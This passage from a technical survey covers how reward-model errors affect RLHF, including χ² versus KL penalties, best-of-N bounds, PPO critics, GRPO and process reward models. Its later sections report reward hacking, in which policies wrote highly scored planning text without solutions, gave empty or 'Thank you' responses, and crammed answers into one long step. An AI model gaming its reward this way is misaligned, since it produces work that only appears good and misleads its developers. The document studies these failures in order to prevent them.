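with both gains per step and in standard deviations. For ρ = 0.9 and χ² = 1, a learned gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of 0.63. If the policy concentrates on something that makes up 0.1% of the reference policy's behaviour, χ² is 999. The learned gain must then exceed 13.8 to guarantee any improvement at all, and even for ρ = 0.99 it must exceed 4.5. In the two-action example above, the correlation is −1 despite the tiny average error, because the action with the higher learned reward is the worse one, so the guarantee does not apply.

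The formula suggests subtracting a multiple of √χ² from the learned reward. Compared with the usual KL penalty on actions, this penalty rises much faster for behaviour that is rare under the reference policy, and it depends on the states a policy reaches as well as its actions. The second difference matters in long tasks. A controller that gives a diabetic patient slightly too little insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far out of the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on actions alone can almost never give a guarantee like theirs. The table gives the true reward in three of their simulations, with the traffic and glucose rewards in thousands.

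| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |

These results use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A developer without access to the true reward could not identify that strength. The theory gives a formula for it, but the formula depends on ρ, which is also unknown in practice.

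### How common extreme errors are

The correlation between a learned reward and the true reward mostly reflects typical behaviour, but optimisation favours behaviour with an extreme learned reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the learned reward as the true reward plus an error, and shows that the outcome depends on the tail of the error's distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

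Suppose the learned reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, exceeding t with probability 1/t³. A new policy raises the probability of rewards above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand and otherwise behaves as before. Its average learned reward rises by at least 1, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.013. With a higher threshold, the same gain requires even less divergence. If the tail probability is e^(−t) instead, the same gain requires a KL divergence of about 1, and raising the threshold does not reduce it. With a heavy tail, a policy can therefore achieve any average learned reward with almost no KL divergence. If the true reward has a light tail, a policy this close to the reference policy cannot be much better than it, so nearly all of the gain in learned reward is error. The χ² penalty is much harder to evade in this way, because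 the change with a KL divergence of 0.013 has a χ² divergence of about 1,000.

Errors with light tails that are independent of the true reward are far less harmful. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with such errors, weakening the KL penalty raises the average true reward without limit if the true reward has no upper limit. This result can fail if the error averages zero at every level of true reward but is not independent of it. In their counterexample, the true reward is normal with standard deviation 1, and the error has standard deviation 2 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Extremely high scores come almost entirely from mediocre outcomes with large errors. The average true reward approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because outcomes with true reward near 1 need a smaller error to reach the same score. With either limit, selecting for higher scores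 eventually stops helping.

To see which case applies in practice, they sampled scores from two open reward models for language, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The distributions looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring one in 1% of responses would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 and a gain of less than 0.03. Heavy tails remain possible, because there are more than 10^2000 possible sequences, too many to search. Capping the score would rule out heavy tails, but it would also hide real differences where the true reward has extremes, as in stock trading.

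Strong optimisation against reward models can lower true quality even when the models' scores look light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that the errors are not independent of quality. A policy optimised towards outputs with high errors may also pick up features that people dislike.

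## How do the bounds apply to fine-tuning a language model?

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This makes text generation an MDP. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token, and the transition appends that token with certainty. There is no discounting, and the only reward is the score for the finished response. Most of the theory therefore treats the whole response as one action, which makes the problem a contextual bandit. Any given policy has the same value under both descriptions.

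### One reward, many tokens

The previous section bounded the regret from a reward error of at most δ by 2δ/(1−γ), which is infinite at γ = 1. But the factor 1/(1−γ) was there because a policy could collect the error at every step, and a language model collects it once per response. A policy's expected score therefore differs from its expected true reward by at most δ, and the same three-step argument gives

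regret ≤ 2δ

for responses of any length. A method that uses only final scores also performs no Bellman updates, so no value errors can build up from step to step.

But training cannot ensure an error of at most δ on every possible response, so the guarantee again depends on coverage, which gets worse as responses get longer. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. If a new policy makes each of 500 tokens 1.05 times as likely as the reference policy does, the response becomes 1.05^500 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁰ times as likely. Even a factor of 1.01 per token makes it 145 times as likely.

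Most of the results below use a coverage coefficient C, which is the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the responses y that the policy π gives. In the notation of the previous section, C is 1 + χ². The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so C is at least e^KL, where KL is the KL divergence of π from the reference policy π_ref. If the KL divergence is 10, C is at least 22,000.

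Long responses can still have good coverage. Suppose 10% of the reference policy's responses solve a maths problem. A policy that gives only those responses, in their original proportions, makes each of them ten times as likely, so C is 10 whether the solutions take 50 tokens or 5,000.

### A limit for every method

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, take the reward model as given and ask how good a response a developer can obtain for a fixed prompt. The developer may sample responses from the reference policy and see each one's probability and score. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the scores over the reference policy's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average score of a comparison policy with coverage C is wrong by at most √(C · ε²).

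They prove that no method can avoid a loss of this order. For any method, and any C from 16 up to the largest value that the reference policy allows, there are a true reward, a reward model with error at most ε and a comparison policy with coverage at most C for which

regret ≥ ¼ · √(C · ε²)

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the responses fall into 100 groups that are equally likely under the reference policy, and the reward model scores every response 0. The true reward is 0.1 for one group and 0 for the others, so ε = √(0.01 × 0.1²) = 0.01. A policy that answers only from the good group has C = 100 and earns 0.1. Because the scores are all the same, they can't guide the choice of group, and any method must choose at least one group no more than 1% of the time. If that group is the good one, the regret is at least 0.099, almost exactly √(C · ε²) = 0.1. More samples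 do not help, because the reward model scores them 0 too.

### Too few samples or too many

Best-of-N samples N responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. For rewards between 0 and 1, and N at least of order C · log(1/ε), Huang and colleagues bound its regret, up to constants, by

C · log(1/ε)/N + √(N · ε²)

The first term covers the risk that none of the N samples is as good as a response from the comparison policy. The second comes from errors in the scores. Best-of-N returns one of its N samples, so it gives any response at most N times as often as the reference policy does. Its own coverage coefficient is therefore at most N, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives √(N · ε²).

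The table evaluates both terms for C = 10 and ε = 0.001, leaving out constants and the logarithm.

| N | Too few samples | Errors in the scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 464 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 1 |

With the best N, the bound is of order (C · ε²)^(1/3), about 0.02 here, while the limit for any method is of order √(C · ε²), about 0.003. A sharper proof could not close this gap because, as Huang and colleagues show, for every N there is a problem with good coverage on which best-of-N has a regret of order ε^(2/3), up to logarithms. N has to be large enough to find good responses but small enough to avoid overrated ones, and no single value of N does both well.

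The loss from best-of-N can grow with N. For example, suppose the reference policy gives one worthless response with probability 1/10,000, and the reward model scores it 1 and all others 0. The others are actually all equally good, and better than the worthless one by 1. Best-of-N returns the worthless response whenever it is among the samples, which has probability 1 − 0.9999^N, or about 1% at N = 100 and 63% at N = 10,000. The same arithmetic applies to the worst case for any N, which is a group of responses with total probability 1/N that the reward model overrates by ε√N. The root-mean-square error is then ε, and best-of-N picks from the group about 63% of the time, for a loss of about 0.63 · √(N · ε²).

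Best-of-N does much better if the comparison policy never makes any response more than C_max times as likely as the reference policy does. One can then imitate the comparison policy by accepting each sample with a suitable probability, which averages 1/C_max. The chance that all N samples are rejected is about e^(−N/C_max), so the first term of the bound falls exponentially in N. With N of order C_max · log(1/ε), the regret falls to √(C_max · ε²), up to a logarithmic factor. In the maths example above, every likelihood ratio is 10, so C_max equals C and a well-chosen N is nearly optimal. For other policies, C_max can be exponentially large while C stays small.

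### Choosing N, and what to measure

The right N depends on C and ε, which a developer does not know. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, estimate the true reward for each N from logged responses, with one observed reward per prompt. They use the fact that best-of-N changes a response's probability by an amount that depends only on its rank. If a fraction F of the reference policy's responses score lower, and ties are negligible, the ratio is

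N · F^(N−1)

At N = 100, the top response becomes 100 times as likely, one at the 99th percentile 37 times as likely, and one at the 95th 0.6 times as likely. A developer can estimate F, the fraction of responses that score lower, by sampling more responses, without knowing the probability of any text. Weighting the logged rewards by these ratios gives an estimate for every N from the same samples.

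At large N, almost all the weight falls on a few logged responses, so the estimates become noisy. Schweisthal and colleagues therefore propose a cautious rule that picks the N with the highest lower confidence bound on improvement over the reference policy, or keeps N = 1 if none of these bounds is positive. With enough data, the chosen policy is with high probability no worse than the reference policy.

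Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question the use of expected reward and squared error as measures. They measure a policy by its win rate instead, because preference data contain only comparisons. The win rate is the share of comparisons the policy wins against the reference policy, with ties counting half. They measure the reward model by how often it puts two reference responses in the wrong order. Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant changes the squared error, but not these two measures or the response that best-of-N picks. They prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal on these measures. This does not contradict the earlier result, because a reward model can order nearly all pairs correctly and still lead to a large loss in expected reward.

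A large N is still harmful on their measure. In the example of the worthless response, the reward model misorders only 0.02% of pairs, but the win rate falls from 50% to 18% at N = 10,000. Sriraman and Block remove this effect with a variant that penalises any probability above M times the reference policy's, and they prove that its guarantee does not weaken as N grows.

### Exponential and linear weights

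The first section gave the policy that maximises the score minus a KL penalty, and a short calculation shows why it is the best. Call it π°, so that π°(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β)/Z. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives, for any policy π and response y,

r̂(y) − β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = β · log Z − β · log(π(y)/π°(y))

Averaging over π's responses turns the left side into the penalised score and the right side into β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π°). Since β · log Z is the same for every policy and the KL divergence is zero only when π = π°, π° is the optimum.

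In the example of the worthless response, this policy multiplies that response's odds, 1 to 9,999, by e^(1/β). The odds become even at β = 1/log(9,999), or about 0.11. If a developer lowers β a little further, the model gives the worthless response most of the time.

A χ² penalty of β · (C − 1)/2 gives a different optimum:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β)

with λ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. The weight now rises in a straight line with the score. The worthless response scores higher by 1, so its ratio exceeds that of the others by 1/β. At β ≈ 0.11, it is about ten times as likely as under the reference policy, a probability of 0.001.

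| β | Worthless response, KL penalty | Worthless response, χ² penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 0.11% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 0.21% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 1.0% |

The difference comes from the rate at which the penalty grows with a response's ratio w. The optimal policy raises w until this rate equals the response's lead in score. The rate is β · (log w + 1) under the KL penalty and β · (w − 1) under the χ² penalty, so going from 10 times to 10,000 times the reference probability raises it by 6.9β under KL and 9,990β under χ². *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule. For a penalty that averages a convex function f(w) over the reference policy's responses, the rate is β · f′(w), and under mild conditions the optimal w is the inverse of f′ applied to the score. With scores between 0 and 1,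 the largest possible ratio is e^(1/β) for KL and 1 + 1/β for χ². At β = 0.1, these are about 22,000 and 11.

The same β may not mean the same strength for the KL and χ² penalties, so a fair comparison uses the best β for each. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. The reference policy gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half of the time. Two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, each have probability 1/(2n), and all other responses are worth 0. With n comparisons, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the fitted reward model may then swap their scores. If it does, and n = 10,000, both penalties have a regret of 0.19 at β = 1, measured against a policy that always gives the safe response. The KL penalty's regret is 0.01 at β = 0.1 and 0.34 at β = 0.05, while the χ² penalty's is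 0.0002 and 0.0003. At β = 1, both policies still give too many poor responses, and at β = 0.05 the KL policy gives the overrated response too often. The KL penalty still has a usable range of β in this example, but the paper also constructs a more elaborate problem in which it fails at every β.

### Why the χ² penalty reaches the limit

The χ² penalty can match the lower bound up to a constant, and the proof is short. Let π̂ be the optimal policy under this penalty, and let Ĉ be the coverage coefficient of π̂.

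1. The reward model underrates the comparison policy by at most √(C · ε²) and overrates π̂ by at most √(Ĉ · ε²).
2. Since π̂ maximises the penalised score, the comparison policy's average score exceeds that of π̂ by at most β · (C − Ĉ)/2.
3. Adding these gives regret ≤ √(C · ε²) + βC/2 + (ε√Ĉ − βĈ/2).
4. The last bracket is at most ε²/(2β), whatever Ĉ is, because the penalty grows with Ĉ and the possible error only with its square root.

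Setting β = ε/√C makes the total 2√(C · ε²). Only the comparison policy's coverage remains in the bound, so this is a form of the pessimism described in the third section. With a KL penalty, step 4 fails because the KL divergence is at most log Ĉ, which grows too slowly to offset an error that can grow as √Ĉ.

Huang, Block and colleagues turn this optimum into a sampling method, InferenceTimePessimism, that requires no training. It draws N responses and uses their scores to estimate λ. It then goes through samples one by one, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β), and returns the first it accepts. For a fixed β, the bound above holds, up to constants, for every sufficiently large N, so extra samples cannot raise the regret above it. In their tests on maths questions, accuracy fell at large N with best-of-N but not with InferenceTimePessimism.

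The method needs more samples than best-of-N with the best choice of N. With C = 10 and ε = 0.001, it needs on the order of 3,200 instead of 464. Some increase is unavoidable, since Huang and colleagues show that any method reaching the limit needs at least about 1/ε samples. The ideal β also depends on C and ε, which are unknown in practice. But a developer who knew both could tune this method to reach the limit, which is not always possible with best-of-N.

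Huang, Zhan and colleagues had earlier used the same penalty in training. They modified direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the formula for the KL optimum to write the reward in terms of the policy, as β · log w plus a constant for each prompt. Their method, χPO, replaces log w with w + log w. With n comparisons, its regret against any comparison policy is of order √(C/n), times a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The corresponding guarantee for DPO requires coverage of every policy it might learn.

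### Counting the penalty as part of the goal

The KL penalty does better if the goal includes it, so that a policy's score is its true reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference policy. Let π*_β be the policy with the highest score. The calculation above, with the true reward in place of r̂, shows that a policy π scores exactly β · KL(π ‖ π*_β) less than π*_β. The KL divergence between two similar policies is roughly proportional to the square of their difference, so a small reward error lowers the score very little.

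Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, turn this into a bound:

penalised regret ≤ (1/β) · E[(r̂ − r)²]

The average is over the optimal policy for some reward between r̂ and r. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often, the true reward of one is higher by 1, and β = 1. The ideal policy picks the better response 73.1% of the time. If the reward model estimates the difference as 0.8, the learned policy picks the better response 69.0% of the time and loses 0.041 in true reward but only 0.0042 in the penalised goal. If the estimate is 0.9, these losses are 0.020 and 0.0010. Halving the error therefore cuts the first loss by about half and the second by about three quarters. A policy that stays slightly too close to the reference gets less reward but also a smaller penalty, and near the optimum these effects almost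 cancel.

This is compatible with the lower bound of Huang, Block and colleagues, which concerns true reward alone and allows any comparison policy with coverage C. The penalised goal compares the learned policy with π*_β, which itself gives up reward to stay near the reference policy. The new bound also averages the squared error over optimised policies, where the error can be much larger than on the training data. In the example of the worthless response, the mean squared error under the reference policy is 0.0004. Dividing it by β ≈ 0.11 gives an estimate of about 0.004 for the penalised regret. The actual penalised regret is 0.92, of which 0.50 is lost reward and 0.42 is the penalty for moving to the worthless response.

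Coverage therefore still matters, and Zhao, Ye and colleagues deal with it by collecting labels in two stages. The first stage labels enough responses from the reference policy to bring the reward error below β everywhere. The remaining errors can then change a response's probability only by a constant factor. An intermediate policy trained on these labels generates the responses for the second stage, which cover those the final policy will produce. To reach a small penalised regret ρ, the second stage needs a number of labels that grows as 1/(βρ), while the usual analysis gives 1/ρ². The poorer the reference policy's coverage, the more labels the first stage needs, but this adds to the total instead of multiplying it. The improvement on 1/ρ² disappears when β is smaller than ρ, because the matching lower bound is then also of order 1/ρ².

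With a fixed dataset there is no second stage, but Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) show in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* that a pessimistic learner still needs only about 1/ρ labels if the data cover π*_β. Under a KL penalty, the number of labels must grow in proportion to that policy's coverage coefficient. Under penalties such as χ², whose marginal penalty rises at least in proportion to w, the 1/ρ rate requires neither pessimism nor a coverage condition. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) proves the same rate for the KL divergence taken in the other direction, which averages over the reference policy's responses. Wu and colleagues extend the quadratic bound to a broad family of penalties when new comparisons arrive during training. Their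 learner's total penalised regret over T rounds grows only as log T.

### Limited prompts, shifting rewards and clipped penalties

The results so far assume that the developer can compute the optimal policy and measure its KL divergence exactly. In practice, the developer has a finite set of prompts and estimates the penalty from sampled responses. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, study the effect of limited prompts. For rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features, they prove that the best policy for n training prompts has a penalised regret of order 1/√n on new prompts, provided the prompts cover the features well enough. Training with T steps of gradient ascent adds a term of order T^(−1/4), so halving that term takes 16 times as many steps. Li and colleagues assume that the true rewards are available during training,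 so their bound leaves out errors in the reward model.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, include those errors. They also include a common shortcut in estimating the penalty. The log-ratio log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) can be extreme for a few responses, so developers often clip it to lie between −τ and τ. Suppose a developer evaluates a fixed policy on n prompts with K responses each, using the reward model's scores and the clipped penalty. With 95% confidence, the result differs from the true penalised value by at most

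(1 + 2βτ) · a + √C · ε + β · (average amount clipped)

where a = 1.48/√n + 1.48/√(nK). The first term is sampling error. The second is the reward shift, where ε is the reward model's error on its own training data and C compares the policy's prompts and responses with those data. The third is the error from clipping, and more data does not reduce it.

With 10,000 prompts, four responses each, β = 0.1, τ = 10 and rewards between 0 and 1, the sampling term is 0.07. If 2% of the responses exceed the clipping limit, by 5 on average, the clipping term is 0.01. If the policy has a KL divergence of 4 from the model that produced the reward data, and the prompts come from the same source, C is at least e⁴ ≈ 55. With ε = 0.05, the reward-shift term is then at least 0.37. At a KL divergence of 10 it would be at least 7.4, which is too large for the bound to be informative when rewards lie between 0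 and 1. The bound is a worst case, so the actual gap may be far smaller.

The formula also gives a rule for choosing τ. A small increase in τ raises the first term at a rate of 2βa and lowers the third at a rate of β times the share of responses that the limit affects. The best τ therefore clips a share of 2a, which is 4.4% of responses in this example and shrinks as the evaluation grows. If every response takes the same amount of compute, one response per prompt makes the best use of a fixed compute budget. If reading a new prompt takes eight times as much compute as writing a response, four responses per prompt are better.

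Neither change affects the reward-shift term. Tang and colleagues point to two ways of reducing it, both requiring new comparisons. More comparisons of the existing kind can lower ε, and comparisons between responses closer to the current policy's can lower C.

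## What do errors in token-level values and step-level rewards do?

Training on the final score alone avoids value errors, but a single score barely shows which of several thousand tokens contributed to it. Developers therefore try to assign credit within the response, either with a critic that estimates the value of unfinished text or with a reward for each step of reasoning. Critic errors distort the training signal, while errors in step rewards change what the model is trained to maximize.

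### A reward 100 tokens away

PPO usually computes advantages by generalised advantage estimation, where λ sets how much the estimate relies on observed rewards instead of the critic. With no discounting, a single reward R at the end and D tokens left to write, the estimate for token t is

Â_t = (1−λ) · [V̂(s_{t+1}) + λV̂(s_{t+2}) + … + λ^(D−2) · V̂(s_{t+D−1})] + λ^(D−1) · R − V̂(s_t)

At the common setting of λ = 0.95, a reward 100 tokens away has a weight of 0.95^100 ≈ 0.006. The other 0.994 goes to the critic's values, with nearly two thirds of the total weight on its values at the next 20 tokens.

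This does no harm if the critic is accurate. Suppose the model makes a fatal mistake 500 tokens before the end. An accurate critic lowers its estimate right after the mistake, so the mistake gets the blame. If the critic's estimate drops only at the last token, most of the blame falls on the last few dozen tokens, and the mistake's share is 0.95^500, less than a hundred-billionth.

A critic trained with the same λ has little chance to improve, because its targets for early tokens consist almost entirely of its own later estimates. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found a second problem, which arises when developers initialise the critic from a reward model, as they often do. The reward model has learned to score only finished responses and gives lower scores to unfinished ones. The critic's estimates therefore rise as the response gets longer,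 so every token looks like an improvement, and the earliest tokens get the most undeserved credit. In their experiments, the language model's responses became much shorter soon after training began, and its accuracy fell.

### Repairing the critic

Yuan and colleagues made two changes. They trained the critic on complete returns from a fixed policy before updating the policy. During the main training, they used λ = 1 for the critic's targets, so that every token's target was the actual final reward, and a lower λ for the policy's advantages.

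They tested this on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, using problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) added a λ that depends on response length, along with four changes unrelated to the critic's estimates. The table gives the percentage of AIME problems solved per attempt, and its two columns come from different training set-ups.

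| Version | Yuan and colleagues | Yue and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain PPO | 5.6 | 5 |
| Full method without critic pretraining | – | 11 |
| Full method without separate λ | 29.4 | 33 |
| Full method without length-adaptive λ | – | 45 |
| Full method | 41.9 | 60 |
| Critic-free method | 35.8 (GRPO) | 50 (DAPO) |

The amount of critic pretraining also mattered. After 100 steps of the main training, the score was 20.6 with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1 with 100 and 25.1 with 150. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the drop at 150 may be due to overfitting. With the critic's λ fixed at 1, the score was 34.3 with a policy λ of 0.9, 41.3 with 0.95, 41.9 with 0.99 and 29.4 with 1, so some reliance on the critic helped once the critic was reasonably good. However, critic errors can bias the policy gradient when the policy's λ is below 1, because the estimate then includes the critic's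 values for later tokens. Yuan and colleagues argue that training the critic with a different λ adds no bias, but this is true only of the value subtracted at the current token.

The length-adaptive rule sets λ = 1 − 1/(αl) for a response of l tokens, with α = 0.05. For 10,000 tokens this gives λ = 0.998, so a reward 100 tokens away keeps 82% of its weight. The first token still depends almost entirely on the critic, because the final reward reaches it with a weight of about e^(−20), or two billionths. This may be why leaving out the pretraining lowers the score so much. The ten-point lead over DAPO is weaker evidence for critics, since removing any one of the four other changes lowers the score by 5 to 14 points.

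### Sampling the values instead

A language model can resume from any unfinished text, whereas most robots and games can't be restarted from an arbitrary point. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) uses this ability to replace the critic. At the start of each reasoning step, it samples nine continuations from the current policy and estimates the value as the fraction that reach the right answer. A step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it. These estimates are noisy but unbiased.

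VinePPO had the highest test accuracy with both the 1.1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K (grade-school level) and the harder MATH. Its lead was wider on MATH, where the 7-billion model reached 42.8% with PPO. The extra sampling made each training step up to five times slower for the small model and twice as slow for the large one. Even so, VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy on MATH in a third of the time with the small model and two thirds with the large one.

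Bootstrapping bias cannot explain this gap, because the best λ for the PPO baseline was 1. At that setting, the advantage is the final reward minus the critic's estimate, which acts only as a baseline, so the critic's errors leave the expected gradient unchanged. However, the advantage still varies with everything the model writes afterwards. If the chance of success is 50%, the final reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, while the difference between two averages of nine samples has a standard deviation of 0.24.

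Kazemnejad and colleagues also compared the critic's estimates with averages over 256 continuations. The critic explained 70% to 90% of the variance in values, enough to count as well trained by the usual standard. But when they sampled five next steps from the same point, the critic identified the best one only slightly more often than chance for most of training. A critic can explain much of the variance by telling easy problems from hard ones, but assigning credit requires comparing steps within one solution.

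Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found the same weakness in a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Base. Sampled values jumped at certain steps, while the critic's estimates stayed nearly flat throughout the response. They trace this partly to the critic's loss. With λ = 1, all T tokens of a response have the same target R, and the average squared error splits into

(v̄ − R)² + variance of the critic's estimates within the response

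where v̄ is their average. For any single response, a flat line at R is therefore the best fit. Over unlimited data, the true values would still minimise the loss, since the same text would sometimes lead to success and sometimes to failure. In practice, a long unfinished text rarely occurs twice, so the critic has to generalise from one outcome per text. Neighbouring texts also differ by a single token and push the critic's weights in nearly the same direction.

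Li, Yan and colleagues' remedy is to apply the critic's loss at only three widely spaced tokens per response. This reduced the critic's squared error by 36%, 11% and 21% at three successive points in the response and improved the resulting policies at both model sizes they tried.

### One score for every token

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, has no critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives every token of response i the advantage

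Â_i = (R_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight responses are correct, every token of those two gets +1.73 and every token of the other six gets −0.58. This removes bootstrapping error. But a mistake that the model later corrects gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem, and a group with eight equal rewards provides no signal. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail.

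PPO behaves similarly when its critic is flat. At λ = 1, PPO's advantage is then R minus almost the same number for every token, so dropping such a critic loses little. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) reports that PPO and even REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, do unexpectedly well on language models, so the group average cannot fully explain GRPO's success.

Without a critic, the gradient estimate is noisier, and the noise can grow with the length of the response. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) bounds the variance of the estimate R · Σ ∇ log π(a_t|s_t), where R is between 0 and 1. The terms of the sum are uncorrelated, so if each has an average squared size of at most C, the variance over H tokens is at most C · H. A response ten times as long may therefore need a batch ten times as large for the same precision.

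More data reduces noise but not bias, so the better method depends on the batch size. Wei and colleagues measure how closely a gradient estimate points in the true direction by the cosine of the angle between them. For a batch of B responses, this is roughly

c / √(1 + ν/B)

where c is the cosine for an unlimited batch and ν measures the noise. Suppose a biased critic gives PPO c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 64 responses per batch, PPO's cosine is 0.50 and GRPO's is 0.25. They are equal at 1,500 responses, and at 4,096 GRPO leads by 0.90 to 0.79.

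More than 1,200 training runs broadly followed this pattern. Wei and colleagues used the length-adaptive λ with three values of α, which for long responses give the final reward a weight of at least 0.00005, 0.14 or 0.51 at the first token. On maths problems with responses of up to 4,096 tokens, GRPO at a batch size of 1,024 overtook the PPO version that relied most on its critic. It only drew level with the other two, at batch sizes of 1,024 and 256. On computer-terminal tasks with up to 65,536 tokens of context, GRPO drew level with the two PPO versions tested only at the largest batch size, 2,048, though these results come from one training run per setting. Critics were worth their extra computation mainly when the budget was small.

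Wei and colleagues report that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, succeeded with GRPO, but that interest is returning as tasks get longer and each response takes more compute to generate. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) trains a critic that writes out its reasoning before it estimates a value. The paper argues that critics resist reward hacking, meaning high scores without good work, because a baseline does not change the expected objective. This again requires λ = 1 for the policy, and rewards for individual steps lack this protection at any λ.

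### Adding up step scores

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the result. The early evidence for step scores came from using them to select among finished answers. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), a model trained on step labels chose better solutions from sets of 500 than models trained on outcomes did.

Training a policy on the sum of step scores brings back the horizon factor. If each score can be off by δ, the sum over n steps can be off by nδ, so the regret bound rises from 2δ for a single final score to 2nδ. Even a constant bias of 0.01 per step adds 1 over 100 steps, which equals the difference between a right answer scored 1 and a wrong one scored 0. If the step scores otherwise sum to the final result, a wrong solution with 200 steps then ties with a right one with 100. A negative bias would instead reward the policy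 for writing fewer steps. A constant bias on a final score would change nothing, because every response would get it once.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) replaced the sum of step scores with the minimum, so a solution's value is the score of its worst step. If every score is within δ of the truth, the lowest score is within δ of the true lowest, regardless of the number of steps. With random errors, more steps still make an unduly low score more likely, but this effect cannot exceed the largest single error.

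The minimum also assigns credit differently. Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.7, and the third contains the mistake.

| Step | Score | Credit with the sum | Credit with the minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| 3 | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

With the sum, each step gets credit for its own score and all later scores, so even the wrong step gets positive credit before any baseline is subtracted. With the minimum, the worst step and the steps before it share the blame, and later steps get none.

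Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 maths problems. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter maths model averaged 39.5% on five benchmarks. With summed step scores, its training collapsed at training step 25, and its average had fallen to around 30% by training step 80. The model had learned to write the planning passages that the reward model scored highly and to leave out the solution. With the minimum step score, the average rose to 49.3%, close to the 48.3% from checking final answers alone, and training needed about 30% as many steps to reach the same accuracy. Combining the step scores with answer checks on a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3%.

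Reward hacking still occurred with the minimum, but later. When step scores were the only reward, the true success rate dropped sharply at step 270 while the learned reward kept rising. Some responses consisted of "Thank you" or nothing at all. The reward model reads from left to right, so it gave such steps high scores because it could not see that no solution followed. A different baseline penalised responses with many steps, and the policy then put its whole answer into one very long step. The policy controls how many steps there are and where they end, so it can exploit any error that depends on either.

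### Learning step rewards from outcomes

Step labels cost more than outcome labels, and it is not obvious that they are necessary. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that under a coverage condition, outcomes are nearly as informative. Their method looks for step rewards whose sums match the observed totals. With n recorded trajectories of H steps, total rewards between 0 and 1, and a finite class 𝓡 of reward functions that contains the true one, the estimated value of any policy π is wrong by at most the order of

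H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|𝓡|/δ) / n)

with probability 1 − δ. C is π's coverage coefficient, here the largest ratio over single states and actions.

This is surprising because errors can cancel within a total. The fitted reward could be too high by 5 at one step and too low by 5 at another. But suppose that two routes, A₁ and A₂, lead to the same state, and two continuations, B₁ and B₂, lead on from it. If the totals for A₁B₁ and A₁B₂ are right, B₁ and B₂ must have the same error, since each cancels the error in A₁. If the total for A₂B₁ is also right, then so is the total for A₂B₂, even if that trajectory never occurred in the data. Jia and colleagues generalize this argument, and in their version the policy only needs coverage of individual states and actions, not of whole trajectories.

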